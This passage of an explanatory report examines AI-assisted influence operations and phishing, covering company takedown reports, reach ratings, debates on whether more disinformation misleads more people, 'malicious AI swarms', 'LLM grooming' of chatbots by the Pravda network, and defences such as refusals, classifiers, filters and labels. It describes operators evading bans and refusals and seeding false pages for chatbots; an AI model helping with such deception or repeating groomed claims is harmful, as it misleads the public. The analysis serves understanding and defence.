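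| Articles for Russian state media | Individual staff and contractors | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT and Telegram | Not rated |

The French company's sites published at least 8,913 articles, and Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different countries. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the articles, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

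Anthropic found that the material reached the widest real audiences when state broadcasters and news agencies distributed it. For example, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan news into Russian-language articles, which several outlets then repeated so that the claims seemed independently confirmed. Even in these cases, the audience for any one piece is hard to establish. One post that Anthropic could match to Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and the company does not know what share of these outlets' work involved Claude.

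In a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2026, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. The user was linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. Six accounts on X each posted one of the tweets. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one with 827 followers got 57. Differences in wording could hardly explain such a large gap, so the size of each account's following probably mattered more. The operation as a whole reached the top of Category Three.

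Two other operations in the same report reached Category Four with much smaller followings on social media. In one, a user who was probably Russian wrote articles that African news sites published under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who does not seem to exist. The user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A Ghanaian site published one article after somebody had deleted the dashes, which left the text garbled. In the other operation, a network spread across several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts usually got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites ran some of its articles.

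### How reliable are the ratings?

Nimmo's categories are based on whether an operation crosses into new communities rather than on how many people it reaches. He thought that crossing mattered more than raw numbers, which operators can inflate with fake accounts. A tweet with 150,000 views belongs to a Category Three operation, while a regional newspaper article with perhaps a few hundred readers can put an operation in Category Four.

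Companies also apply the scale unevenly, so a difference of one category between two operations means little. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three but found no evidence that its stories had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them, which would make it Category Two under Nimmo's definitions. OpenAI put the June 2026 campaigns in Category One because they stayed on one platform, although it wrote that the first group's comments had appeared on several platforms.

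A more serious criticism is that the scale was made for operations that aim to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly when operators try to build relationships or become part of a community. Anthropic made the same point about its 2025 case. An account that spends months befriending 50 people in a local group would rank in Category One, even if it influenced all of them. This matters more now that models can keep up many conversations at once. The experiments described earlier suggest that such conversations can change opinions, but they give little evidence of how often real operations succeed this way.

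### What company reports can and can't show

AI companies can see evidence that nobody else can, such as plans before anyone carries them out and operators' instructions to staff. But each company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI could not see what the "cyber special operations" teams did with open-weight models, and it learned about their work only because one user asked for help with paperwork.

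The companies also tend to catch careless people. The Iranian operators used foreign phone numbers and software to hide their location, but then told Claude where they worked. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A careful operator who used an open-weight model would leave no such record, so the published cases may make influence operations look clumsier than they are.

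On the other hand, the companies choose which cases to publish and, as with the scam cases, tend to pick striking ones, which makes sophisticated use look more typical than it is. Reach is also uncertain in both directions. Anthropic stopped several operations before they built an audience, so their low ratings don't show how they would have done if left alone. And a company has some incentive to make its investigators look effective and the harm done with its product look small.

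The companies sometimes check each other's work. A tip from OpenAI started the Kenyan case, one from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of "Dr Godsin", and one from the research group All Eyes on Wagner started the Central African case. These exchanges make the attributions more credible, but because of them, two reports on the same operation are not always independent discoveries.

### Evidence from outside the AI companies

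Social media platforms can find an operation whichever model it uses. Meta identified some form of generative AI in every influence network it described in August 2026, which it considered a real change from a year earlier. The finding covers everything from a single fake profile picture to fully automated production, so it doesn't show how many networks used language models. Meta also selects which cases it reports.

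Meta's largest example of automated commenting came from a firm in Israel that probably worked for several clients. The firm ran accounts posing as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in countries including France, Britain, Togo and Angola. In a method the operators called "Mother-Child", clusters of fake accounts used AI to write relevant comments under these accounts' posts, which made the posts look popular and helped them spread. The network spent only around $100 on advertising but had about 248,000 followers on Instagram, far more than the Burke Institute. Meta does not say how many of the followers were real people or whether the comments attracted them.

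An Iranian network attracted about 79,400 Instagram followers with political memes, some AI-generated, while its operators posed as American students, activists and designers. They also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate. None agreed, according to a Meta spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

The European Union's diplomatic service has also found that AI-generated text, synthetic audio and manipulated video have gone from experiments to routine tools of foreign information manipulation. This is according to a summary of its report by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. Of all the incidents it documented, including those without AI, the diplomatic service attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and left most of the rest unattributed.

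In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which set out a system for profiling individuals and using AI to write messages tailored to them. The documents included profiles of more than 100 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such operations. Leaked documents can reveal ambitions that never appear in an American company's logs, but they may describe what a firm hopes to sell as well as what it can do.

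The academic study of DC Weekly, the Russian-backed site discussed earlier, comes closest to measuring what a model added to a real operation, because it compared the site before and after the switch to AI and did not rely on an AI company's account of events. But the participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, so the study could not measure how many more people the site misled.

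## Does more disinformation mean more people misled?

Language models make disinformation cheaper to produce, but most of the operations described above already produced far more than anyone read. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that false content usually goes unread and that fears about AI's effect on it are "overblown". Counts from the 2024 elections mostly support their argument. It is weaker for places and subjects that few reliable sources cover, and it hardly applies to a different harm, in which people stop believing true things.

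### The sceptical argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a larger supply of false stories matters only if people want false stories they can't already find, and they see no sign of that. False stories were cheap to make and free to read long before language models existed, and most of them went unnoticed. Someone who wants to read that vaccines are dangerous can already find articles that say so.

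A false story can't mislead anyone until somebody sees it, and people can look at only so many things in a day.

The few people who read a lot of misinformation tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they go looking for it. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that demand matters more than availability.

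Finally, poor quality rarely made false content less effective. Photoshop has let people make convincing fakes for decades, but many still put a false caption on a real photograph, which is good enough for an audience that likes the story. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), written by two of the three researchers after the 2024 elections, adds that people judge a video largely by who shares it, so a poor phone clip from the BBC will have more impact than a flawless one from a stranger.

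AI can also improve reliable news, and most people see far more of that than of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

### What happens when only the supply grows

The argument is easier to follow as a multiplication:

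people misled = items made × views per item × share of viewers persuaded

Suppose that propagandists publish 1,000 false articles, that each gets 10,000 views, and that 1% of viewers believe what they read. If every view is a different person, the articles mislead 100,000 people. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows what could happen if AI lets the propagandists publish ten times as much.

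| | Items | Views per item | Share persuaded | People misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| More items, unlimited attention | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| More items, fixed attention | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| More items, 50% more attention | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1% | 150,000 |
| More items, fixed attention, better persuasion | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 200,000 |

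If false content gets a fixed total of *V* views, each of *N* items gets *V*/*N* of them. If a share *p* of viewers is persuaded, the number of people misled is *N* × (*V*/*N*) × *p* = *Vp*, which does not depend on the number of items.

A limit on people's time is not enough to guarantee this result. The time they spend online may be fixed, but the share of it that goes to false content is not, and a flood of false stories could push reliable ones out of their feeds. Sceptics answer this with their claim about demand, that if most people get their news from a few familiar outlets, extra false stories mostly compete with each other for the same small audience. Their argument depends on this claim, which seems less secure for people who read whatever an algorithm puts in front of them.

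### What researchers counted in elections

Many experts expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls. Most counts from that period found that AI played a small part:

| Sample | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
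| Election misinformation in the United States | About 6% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| 91,452 misleading posts on X, 2023 to early 2025 | About 5% |

Simon and Altay collected all of these figures except the last. They also cite researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, who found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation in the 2024 British election and 11 in the European and French elections combined.

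The most frequently quoted figure is that about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. It appears in the review by Bengio and colleagues, but it comes from Meta and covers only Meta's platforms.

The figure for X comes from Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. Users of X can write notes correcting misleading posts, and X displays a note once people with different views rate it as helpful. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to classify whether each displayed note referred to AI-generated content. Three assistants then checked 400 of the posts. They agreed with the model in about 75% of their ratings of posts it had labelled as AI, but they judged that AI was involved in 22% of their ratings of posts it had labelled as not AI.

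That second number matters a lot because the model put about 95% of all posts in the "not AI" group. If the assistants' ratings were all correct, the AI share would be about 25% instead of 5%. The assistants often disagreed with each other, so many of these extra cases are probably mistakes, but the true share could easily be well above 5%.

These counts also tend to miss text written by language models. About 93% of the AI posts on X contained an image or video. A strange picture is much easier to recognise as AI than a competent paragraph, so a false article written by a model would usually count as ordinary misinformation. Many misleading posts never enter the data. Fortune (2024) reported on a study of 283 misleading posts about the American election, and X had failed to display accurate notes on 209 of them.

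A small share of posts could still attract a larger share of views. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI posts were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts. However, the AI posts were slightly less believable, and 30% of a sample of them were entertainment, compared with 17% of the other posts. Posts shared as entertainment may reach many people but mislead very few.

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces, such as unexpected gaps between polls and results. They think the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. That seems right, though a subtle effect could still matter, because a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election even though it is too small to stand out from ordinary polling error.

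Simon and Altay's stronger evidence is that changing votes is hard by any method. American campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle. Yet Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections.

### The 2026 midterms

Comparable counts for later elections are scarce. For the American midterms of November 2026, the clearest figures are about advertising. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements. By October, the project had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate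 Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns.

This is an enormous increase in supply, but $137 million is less than 1% of what the 2024 cycle cost, and without AI the campaigns would probably have spent most of it on other attack advertisements. The advertisements do avoid the usual difficulty of finding an audience, because campaigns pay for one. But the figures don't show how many viewers believed the invented scenes were real, or whether any changed their vote.

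### Swarms of artificial people

The strongest replies to the sceptics concern factors other than the amount of disinformation. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) accept that earlier operations had limited reach. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues attribute the limited reach partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, constraints that AI could remove.

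Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, they say a swarm acts more like a social organism than a megaphone.

Such a swarm might map a social network, join a local group, and learn its slang. Its agents could then like each other's posts, agree with one another in different words, and repeat whatever got the best response. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a claim may become more convincing even if the argument for it is no better.

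Fake comments exploit the normally sensible habit of trusting a claim more when many people agree with it. If 11 people independently judge a claim, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If one operator writes all 11 comments, they are worth no more than a single opinion, but a reader who can't tell will trust them as if they were independent.

A swarm could therefore increase the share of viewers persuaded, and perhaps the number of views, because platforms promote posts that seem popular. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. The nearest documented case is probably that of the commercial operator described earlier, who let Claude decide how fake accounts should respond to posts, but nobody measured whether those accounts changed any opinions.

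The 2016 example also partly supports the sceptics. If the same small group saw most of the Russian content because they were most interested in it, more labour would not have spread it to everyone else. A swarm would have to gain acceptance in communities that had no interest in its message.

Some harms don't require many people to believe anything. Schroeder and colleagues worry that thousands of artificial personas could harass a journalist or politician until they withdrew from public life. A few people who believe misinformation can also be dangerous. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation.

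### Conversation instead of broadcasting

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as "entirely speculative". Since then, experiments have shown that a direct conversation with a model can change people's opinions considerably. A propagandist who could hold millions of such conversations might therefore persuade a much larger share of people than one who publishes articles.

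But conversation is also limited by people's attention. Someone who chats for nine minutes could have scrolled past dozens of posts in that time, and most participants in the experiments had agreed to talk. The experiment with hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use found very little effect. Romance scammers do find strangers who will talk for weeks, but they can make many thousands of dollars from one victim, while a propagandist who succeeds has changed only one person's mind.

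Simon and Altay also doubt that a close relationship with an AI would be especially persuasive, because there is little evidence that people change their politics to match even a romantic partner's. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because couples tend to have similar politics from the start, which leaves less to change, and few people choose a partner to change that person's politics.

### Places with little else to read

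The sceptical argument depends on a false story having a lot of competition. It has hardly any in a data void, a subject on which little information is available, such as a local election, the first hours after an attack, or a national debate in a language with few fact-checkers. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger impact there, but see no reason why it would do better than authentic content. But there may be no authentic content to compete with. A model also makes it affordable to write for audiences once too small to justify the cost of a human propagandist.

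The evidence is thinnest in these places. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they rely mostly on studies of rich democracies with competitive media. The data from X covers more than 60 languages, but six of them account for 89% of the posts. The other languages may have little misinformation, or few people correcting it.

The effect of a single piece of disinformation is hard to judge. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that implicated the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and a pro-Russian candidate won. Researchers cited by Simon and Altay argue that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explain both the recording's popularity and the result. They may be right, but nobody knows how Slovaks would have voted without the recording.

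Small news outlets are another weak point. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. The quality of the writing did matter here, because it had to convince an editor. Publication then gave the stories an audience and some of the outlets' credibility.

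### False pages written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish the same articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites mainly target the software that collects text for language models, and call the tactic "LLM grooming". A developer might train a new model on the false articles, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web for an answer.

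If the tactic works, a page that nobody visits can reach anyone who asks a chatbot about its subject. Şimşek (2026), in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, cites weekly use of AI search tools in December 2025 at 24% of people overall and 40% of adults under 25. Xinhua describes an American survey in which about two in five voters had received election information from an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

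Audits of chatbots have produced very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was actively promoting, and some of its prompts imitated a user who already believed them or wanted help spreading them. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mostly on narrow subjects that reputable sources had not covered, and concluded that these data voids explained the citations better than successful grooming did.

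The Brennan Center's tests in 2026 fit this explanation. According to Ahmed, popular chatbots consistently rejected widespread election conspiracy theories, such as the claim that voting machines are rigged. Reliable sources have debunked those theories many times, so a chatbot has plenty of accurate material to draw on.

However, data voids may become more common. Şimşek notes that people are nearly twice as likely to follow a link to a source when Google doesn't show them an AI summary, and cites a forecast that search traffic to publishers will fall by more than 40% within three years. If news organisations lose that income and report less, networks like Pravda will have more voids to fill. The sceptical argument depends on a large supply of reliable news, which AI could reduce even if nobody uses it to deceive.

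### The liar's dividend

Disinformation can also do harm by making people doubt what is true. Liars benefit when they can dismiss real evidence as fake, which is called the "liar's dividend". For example, a politician caught on tape can claim that AI made the recording. This kind of excuse is older than today's AI tools. By 2017, Donald Trump was questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which he boasted about groping women.

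Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real political scandal and then read an invented response from the politician. Claiming that the story was misinformation won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent. The claim worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media. The researchers ran these experiments before realistic AI video was common, so the claim may work better against video now.

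In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. But they saw only one short video, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted.

For *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, researchers interviewed 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain. The interviewees saw AI partly as a cheaper way to make familiar kinds of misleading content, but regarded lifelike audio and video as something new. Chatbots may be little help in checking a suspicious clip. In the Brennan Center's tests, most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves.

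Simon and Altay expect people to rely more on sources they already trust instead of doubting everything. This would protect established news organisations, but it would make it harder for an unknown witness with a genuine phone video of a crime to be believed.

False content is rare, which is reassuring in the argument about supply but makes a general loss of trust more worrying. Suppose someone sees 98 true stories for every two false ones and believes 70% of the true ones. If growing suspicion reduces this to 69%, they lose about one true belief per 100 stories. For them to gain one false belief instead, the share of false stories they believe would have to rise by about 50 percentage points. Simon, Altay and Mercier give a related warning that exaggerated fears about AI could reduce trust in accurate news.

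### Which observations would favour each side?

Both sides expect more AI-generated disinformation, so an increase would not settle the argument. A better test is what share of people's total viewing goes to false content, and who is watching it. If AI produces a growing share of false content but the audience remains the same committed minority, and no larger, the sceptics are right. If people who never looked for false stories start to see many more of them, demand is a weaker limit than the sceptics think. Most of the data needed to check this is available only to the platforms.

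The best evidence that swarms sway people would be a measured change of opinion in a community that artificial accounts had joined, compared with similar communities without them. The sceptics' case would be stronger if investigators exposed several capable swarms that had run for months and found no such change.

Researchers could test for chatbot contamination by asking chatbots the same questions in several languages as new false pages appear. Grooming is probably working if chatbots repeat a false claim more often even though reliable sources cover the subject well. If the errors disappear once a reliable source covers the subject, the problem is the data void.

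To measure the liar's dividend, researchers would need to show people genuine recordings year after year. If people increasingly rejected these recordings, especially ones from sources they used to trust, that would be a serious sign of harm even if hardly anyone believed the fakes.

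## Which defences work?

Defenders can target the model that writes a deceptive message, the account used to access the model, the channel that carries the message, its recipient, or the login or payment the attacker wants. Controls on logins and payments look the most durable because they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. Measures that depend on recognising AI-written text are already weak, and better models will probably weaken them further.

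### Refusals, classifiers and bans

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. This works best when the harm is obvious from the request, which is seldom the case with deception. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused when asked outright for a phishing email, but a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A model that refused to write any invitation to a research project couldn't help people who run real ones. The models in the study never refused to look up public information about the targets, which is also routine work for recruiters and journalists.

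Companies also use misuse classifiers, separate programs that flag likely abuse in users' requests or a model's replies. A classifier that processes a whole conversation can detect a purpose that no single message reveals. Chen and colleagues report in their review of AI-written phishing that researchers have paid little attention to defences that act on requests. Only three of the 18 defences in the review did so, while the other 15 examined text that a model had already written. Bengio and colleagues rate filters on requests and replies as very effective at reducing misuse in general, but note that some attacks still get past them.

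Patterns across an account can reveal more than any one conversation. The instructions behind the fake dating profiles looked like ordinary role-play, but millions of such messages from one customer are less likely to have an innocent explanation.

Once a company recognises such a pattern, it can ban the account. Bans and refusals slow operators down but don't stop determined ones. The person who mass-produced false news in Bangladesh kept switching accounts, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Monitoring may do more good by exposing operations than by withholding text from them, since the company can share what it learns with the platforms that host the fake accounts.

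### When nobody can see the requests

All of these measures need a company that stands between the user and the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account that can be suspended, and nobody else sees their requests. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own hardware to run the largest experiment so far on personalised phishing. OpenAI's GPT-4o had supplied training examples about fictitious people, but no AI company saw a request that named a real target.

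A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability before releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering sexual content out of training data as a promising way to make non-consensual intimate images harder to produce, and developers can filter out hazardous biology in a similar way. There is no comparable material to filter out for deception, because it relies on the same skills as writing a friendly email or a persuasive job application.

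Safeguards on the best commercial models still have some value because they push criminals towards weaker models, such as the small ones that the human expert easily beat in Braunschweig. That protection lasts only as long as freely available models remain noticeably worse at writing to strangers.

### Can filters catch the messages?

Two tests of phishing filters gave almost opposite results. Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system, which flagged 1 of 3,949. They had exempted their server from filtering during the live experiment, so filtering did not affect the click rates. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails, and it detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones.

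The university's spam filter and Claude were tested on different emails, so the results don't show that a language model is thousands of times better than a spam filter. The filter also had to decide what to block for thousands of staff who need their real mail, whereas the researchers asked Claude how suspicious each email was and counted any rating above 50% as a detection. Most of the phishing emails in Claude's test came from one prompt template, so they may have resembled each other.

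Claude caught all 310 emails written by AI models or human experts, but missed 10 of the 53 everyday phishing emails, which the researchers had taken mostly from online databases and expected to be easy to detect. Not all models detect phishing this well. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails sent to the study's volunteers, and wrongly flagged two of the legitimate emails.

The most serious limitation is that only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. If Claude wrongly flagged 15% of all legitimate emails, it would still get through 18 of them without a mistake about one time in 20. In a real mailbox, where almost everything is legitimate, the false alarm rate matters enormously. Suppose that a share *b* of emails is phishing, and that a filter catches a share *s* of the phishing and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The share of flagged emails that really are phishing is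 then:

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 1 email in 1,000 is phishing, an office that receives 100,000 emails gets 100 phishing emails and 99,900 legitimate ones. A filter that detects 97.25% of phishing catches about 97 of the 100. What else it flags depends on *f*:

| False alarm rate | Legitimate emails flagged | Share of flagged emails that are phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
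| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 15% | 14,985 | 0.6% |

Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, the flagged emails would include ten legitimate ones for every phishing email, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to check about 3,000 legitimate emails without a single false alarm.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of ten detectors, five from universities and five from industry. Nine did worse on AI-written text than on human-written text. The detector that did best on human-written text scored 0.78 on it but 0.53 on AI-written text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The human-written and AI-written texts came from different sources, so AI authorship may explain only part of the drop.

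Their results suggest that the weaker filters checked for urgent language and requests to log in or submit information, neither of which appears in a polite invitation to collaborate. Among AI-written phishing emails that the best academic detector caught, urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in those that the best industrial detector missed than in those it also caught. Requests to log in or submit information were also rarer in the missed emails.

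Filters are more likely to work when they look for what an attacker reuses. Czybik and colleagues note that the names of their invented senders would have been a reliable signal once somebody had spotted the campaign. An attacker can change names too, but buying and setting up new internet domains takes more effort than asking a model to reword an email.

### Takedowns, watermarks and provenance

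Social media platforms can similarly remove fake accounts without working out who wrote the posts. The operators of the Takaichi campaign reportedly lost almost 200 accounts within days. Scam compounds paid $70 to $100 for a profile. At that price, replacing 200 accounts would cost $14,000 to $20,000, while a model could rewrite 200 posts for less than $5. Accounts are therefore a better target than text, as Georgetown's researchers advised in 2021. But the number of accounts removed is a poor measure of success, since many had hardly any real readers.

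Developers can make AI content recognisable by watermarking it with a hidden signal, such as a statistical pattern in word choice, that software can later check for. Bengio and colleagues warn that skilled people can remove watermarks or fool the detectors, especially with open-weight models. A developer can instead log everything its model produces and compare suspicious content with the log, but this is hard to do at scale and means storing users' private conversations. Both methods are more likely to identify content from a careless student than from a propaganda unit that has reason to avoid detection.

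Provenance records help honest people prove that their material is genuine. A camera can attach a digital signature to a recording, which anyone can later use to check where the recording came from. Better fakes do not weaken this method, because it does not depend on judging whether a video looks real. It could also make it harder for a politician to dismiss an authentic recording as AI-generated. But most genuine recordings have no signature, so a missing one does not prove that a recording is fake, and the method does not help a witness whose old phone cannot sign recordings.

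### Do labels and warnings protect people?

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warnings raised people's accuracy at recognising AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. The second figure seems to come from *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), in which people in Britain watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. For some viewers, one of the clips was a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI.

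Without a warning, 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real clips. Another group was told beforehand that at least one clip was fake, and 21.6% of them selected only the deepfake. Choosing one clip at random would have been right 20% of the time. Among people who did choose only one clip, 39.3% were right, so they had some ability to spot the deepfake. But 45% of the warned group selected more than one clip, which meant they mistook at least one real clip for a fake.

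The 10.7% is probably the share of unwarned people who singled out the deepfake when asked whether anything had seemed odd. If so, the two groups answered different questions, and the apparent doubling overstates how much the warning helped. The experiment also didn't test labels on the fake itself, which most proposed laws require.

Labels on individual items have different effects on arguments, pictures and videos. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and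 the 95% interval rules out a reduction of more than about 2 points. Yet 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

Labels had a larger effect on AI-generated images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and reduced willingness to share the posts by somewhat less. The difference from text makes sense because a photograph is evidence that something happened, and it loses most of that value when people learn it is artificial, whereas an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected the factual errors in their messages, so readers had little reason to reject them.

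Even for video, a warning does not completely undo the damage. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a secretly filmed official admitting to a bribe and asked whether he was guilty. Answers ran from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). These are the averages from their second experiment:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
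|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

When noise drowned out the confession, the average was −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect. Across the three experiments, the video still influenced people who said they believed the warning. Some may have been playing along with the story, since the official was fictional and the video was the only evidence they had. It is also worrying that merely mentioning deepfakes made people less willing to believe a genuine confession (right-hand column).

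### Can people learn to resist phishing?

Companies usually train staff against phishing by sending them harmless test emails and teaching those who click. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies through a year of such training. The success rate of the test emails nearly halved within six months and then stayed close to the industry average of 4.1%. Employees who took extra lessons after falling for a test email were, on average, 70% less likely to do something unsafe in a later one.

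Earlier field experiments also found some benefit. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes one that covered all 25,579 email users at a South African institution. Of the people who fell for an email in the first week, 976 did not fall for the one in the second. Some of them would probably have ignored the second email anyway, since few people click on every email. In another experiment, with 355 students and staff, teaching people to pause and pay attention worked better than giving them more rules.

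How people are trained matters more now that a model can write without mistakes. Spelling errors and clumsy phrasing are no longer reliable warning signs, and people trained to look for them may trust a fluent email too much. Results from Braunschweig suggest a similar gap between standard test emails and tailored ones. In 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on the university's test emails about passwords. In the later experiment, the click rate for a similar email was only 4.1%, though holidays and unused accounts may explain part of the fall. Yet the same workforce clicked on about 10% of the tailored emails.

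Czybik and colleagues call the research on training mixed but still recommend teaching people about personalised phishing. Heiding and colleagues are more pessimistic, because staff pay little attention and forget what they learn, and the material soon goes out of date. The most useful habit to teach is probably checking the request through a second channel, such as a phone call, because it does not depend on judging the writing. Models recommended this when Heiding and colleagues asked them how to answer suspicious emails.

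People can also share less personal information online. Czybik and colleagues suggest that organisations remove unnecessary personal details, though a university can hardly hide its staff's names and roles. Shortening a profile may achieve little if a few useful facts remain, since the small models performed worst when given long profiles.

### Protecting logins and payments

Some people will always click on malicious links, so Czybik and colleagues consider technical limits on the damage to be the most reliable protection. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code or a physical security key. An attacker can't log in with the password alone. A caller may still persuade someone to read out a code, but a security key avoids this risk by working only with the genuine website. Organisations can also restrict what each account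 can reach, so that one stolen login does not open the whole network.

For payments, the equivalent of a second factor is a call-back. Before sending money or changing a supplier's bank details, an employee phones the person who supposedly asked, using a number already on file. A fake video call convinced the Arup employee, but a call to the real finance chief would probably have stopped the theft, however good the fakes were.

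Call-backs are much less useful in a romance scam, because the victim wants to pay and believes they know the recipient. The bank may be the only party that sees anything wrong. It can delay an unusual transfer and ask the customer about it. As with the flagged emails, most of the payments it questions will be legitimate, but a short delay does less harm than the loss of someone's savings. Delays work best against scams that rely on urgency, but a gang that has spent two months on a victim can wait a few more days and coach the victim on what to tell the bank.

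Banks have more reason to stop fraud if they share the loss. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for customers who launder money. The rules do not cover international payments, which limits their use against gangs that move money abroad.

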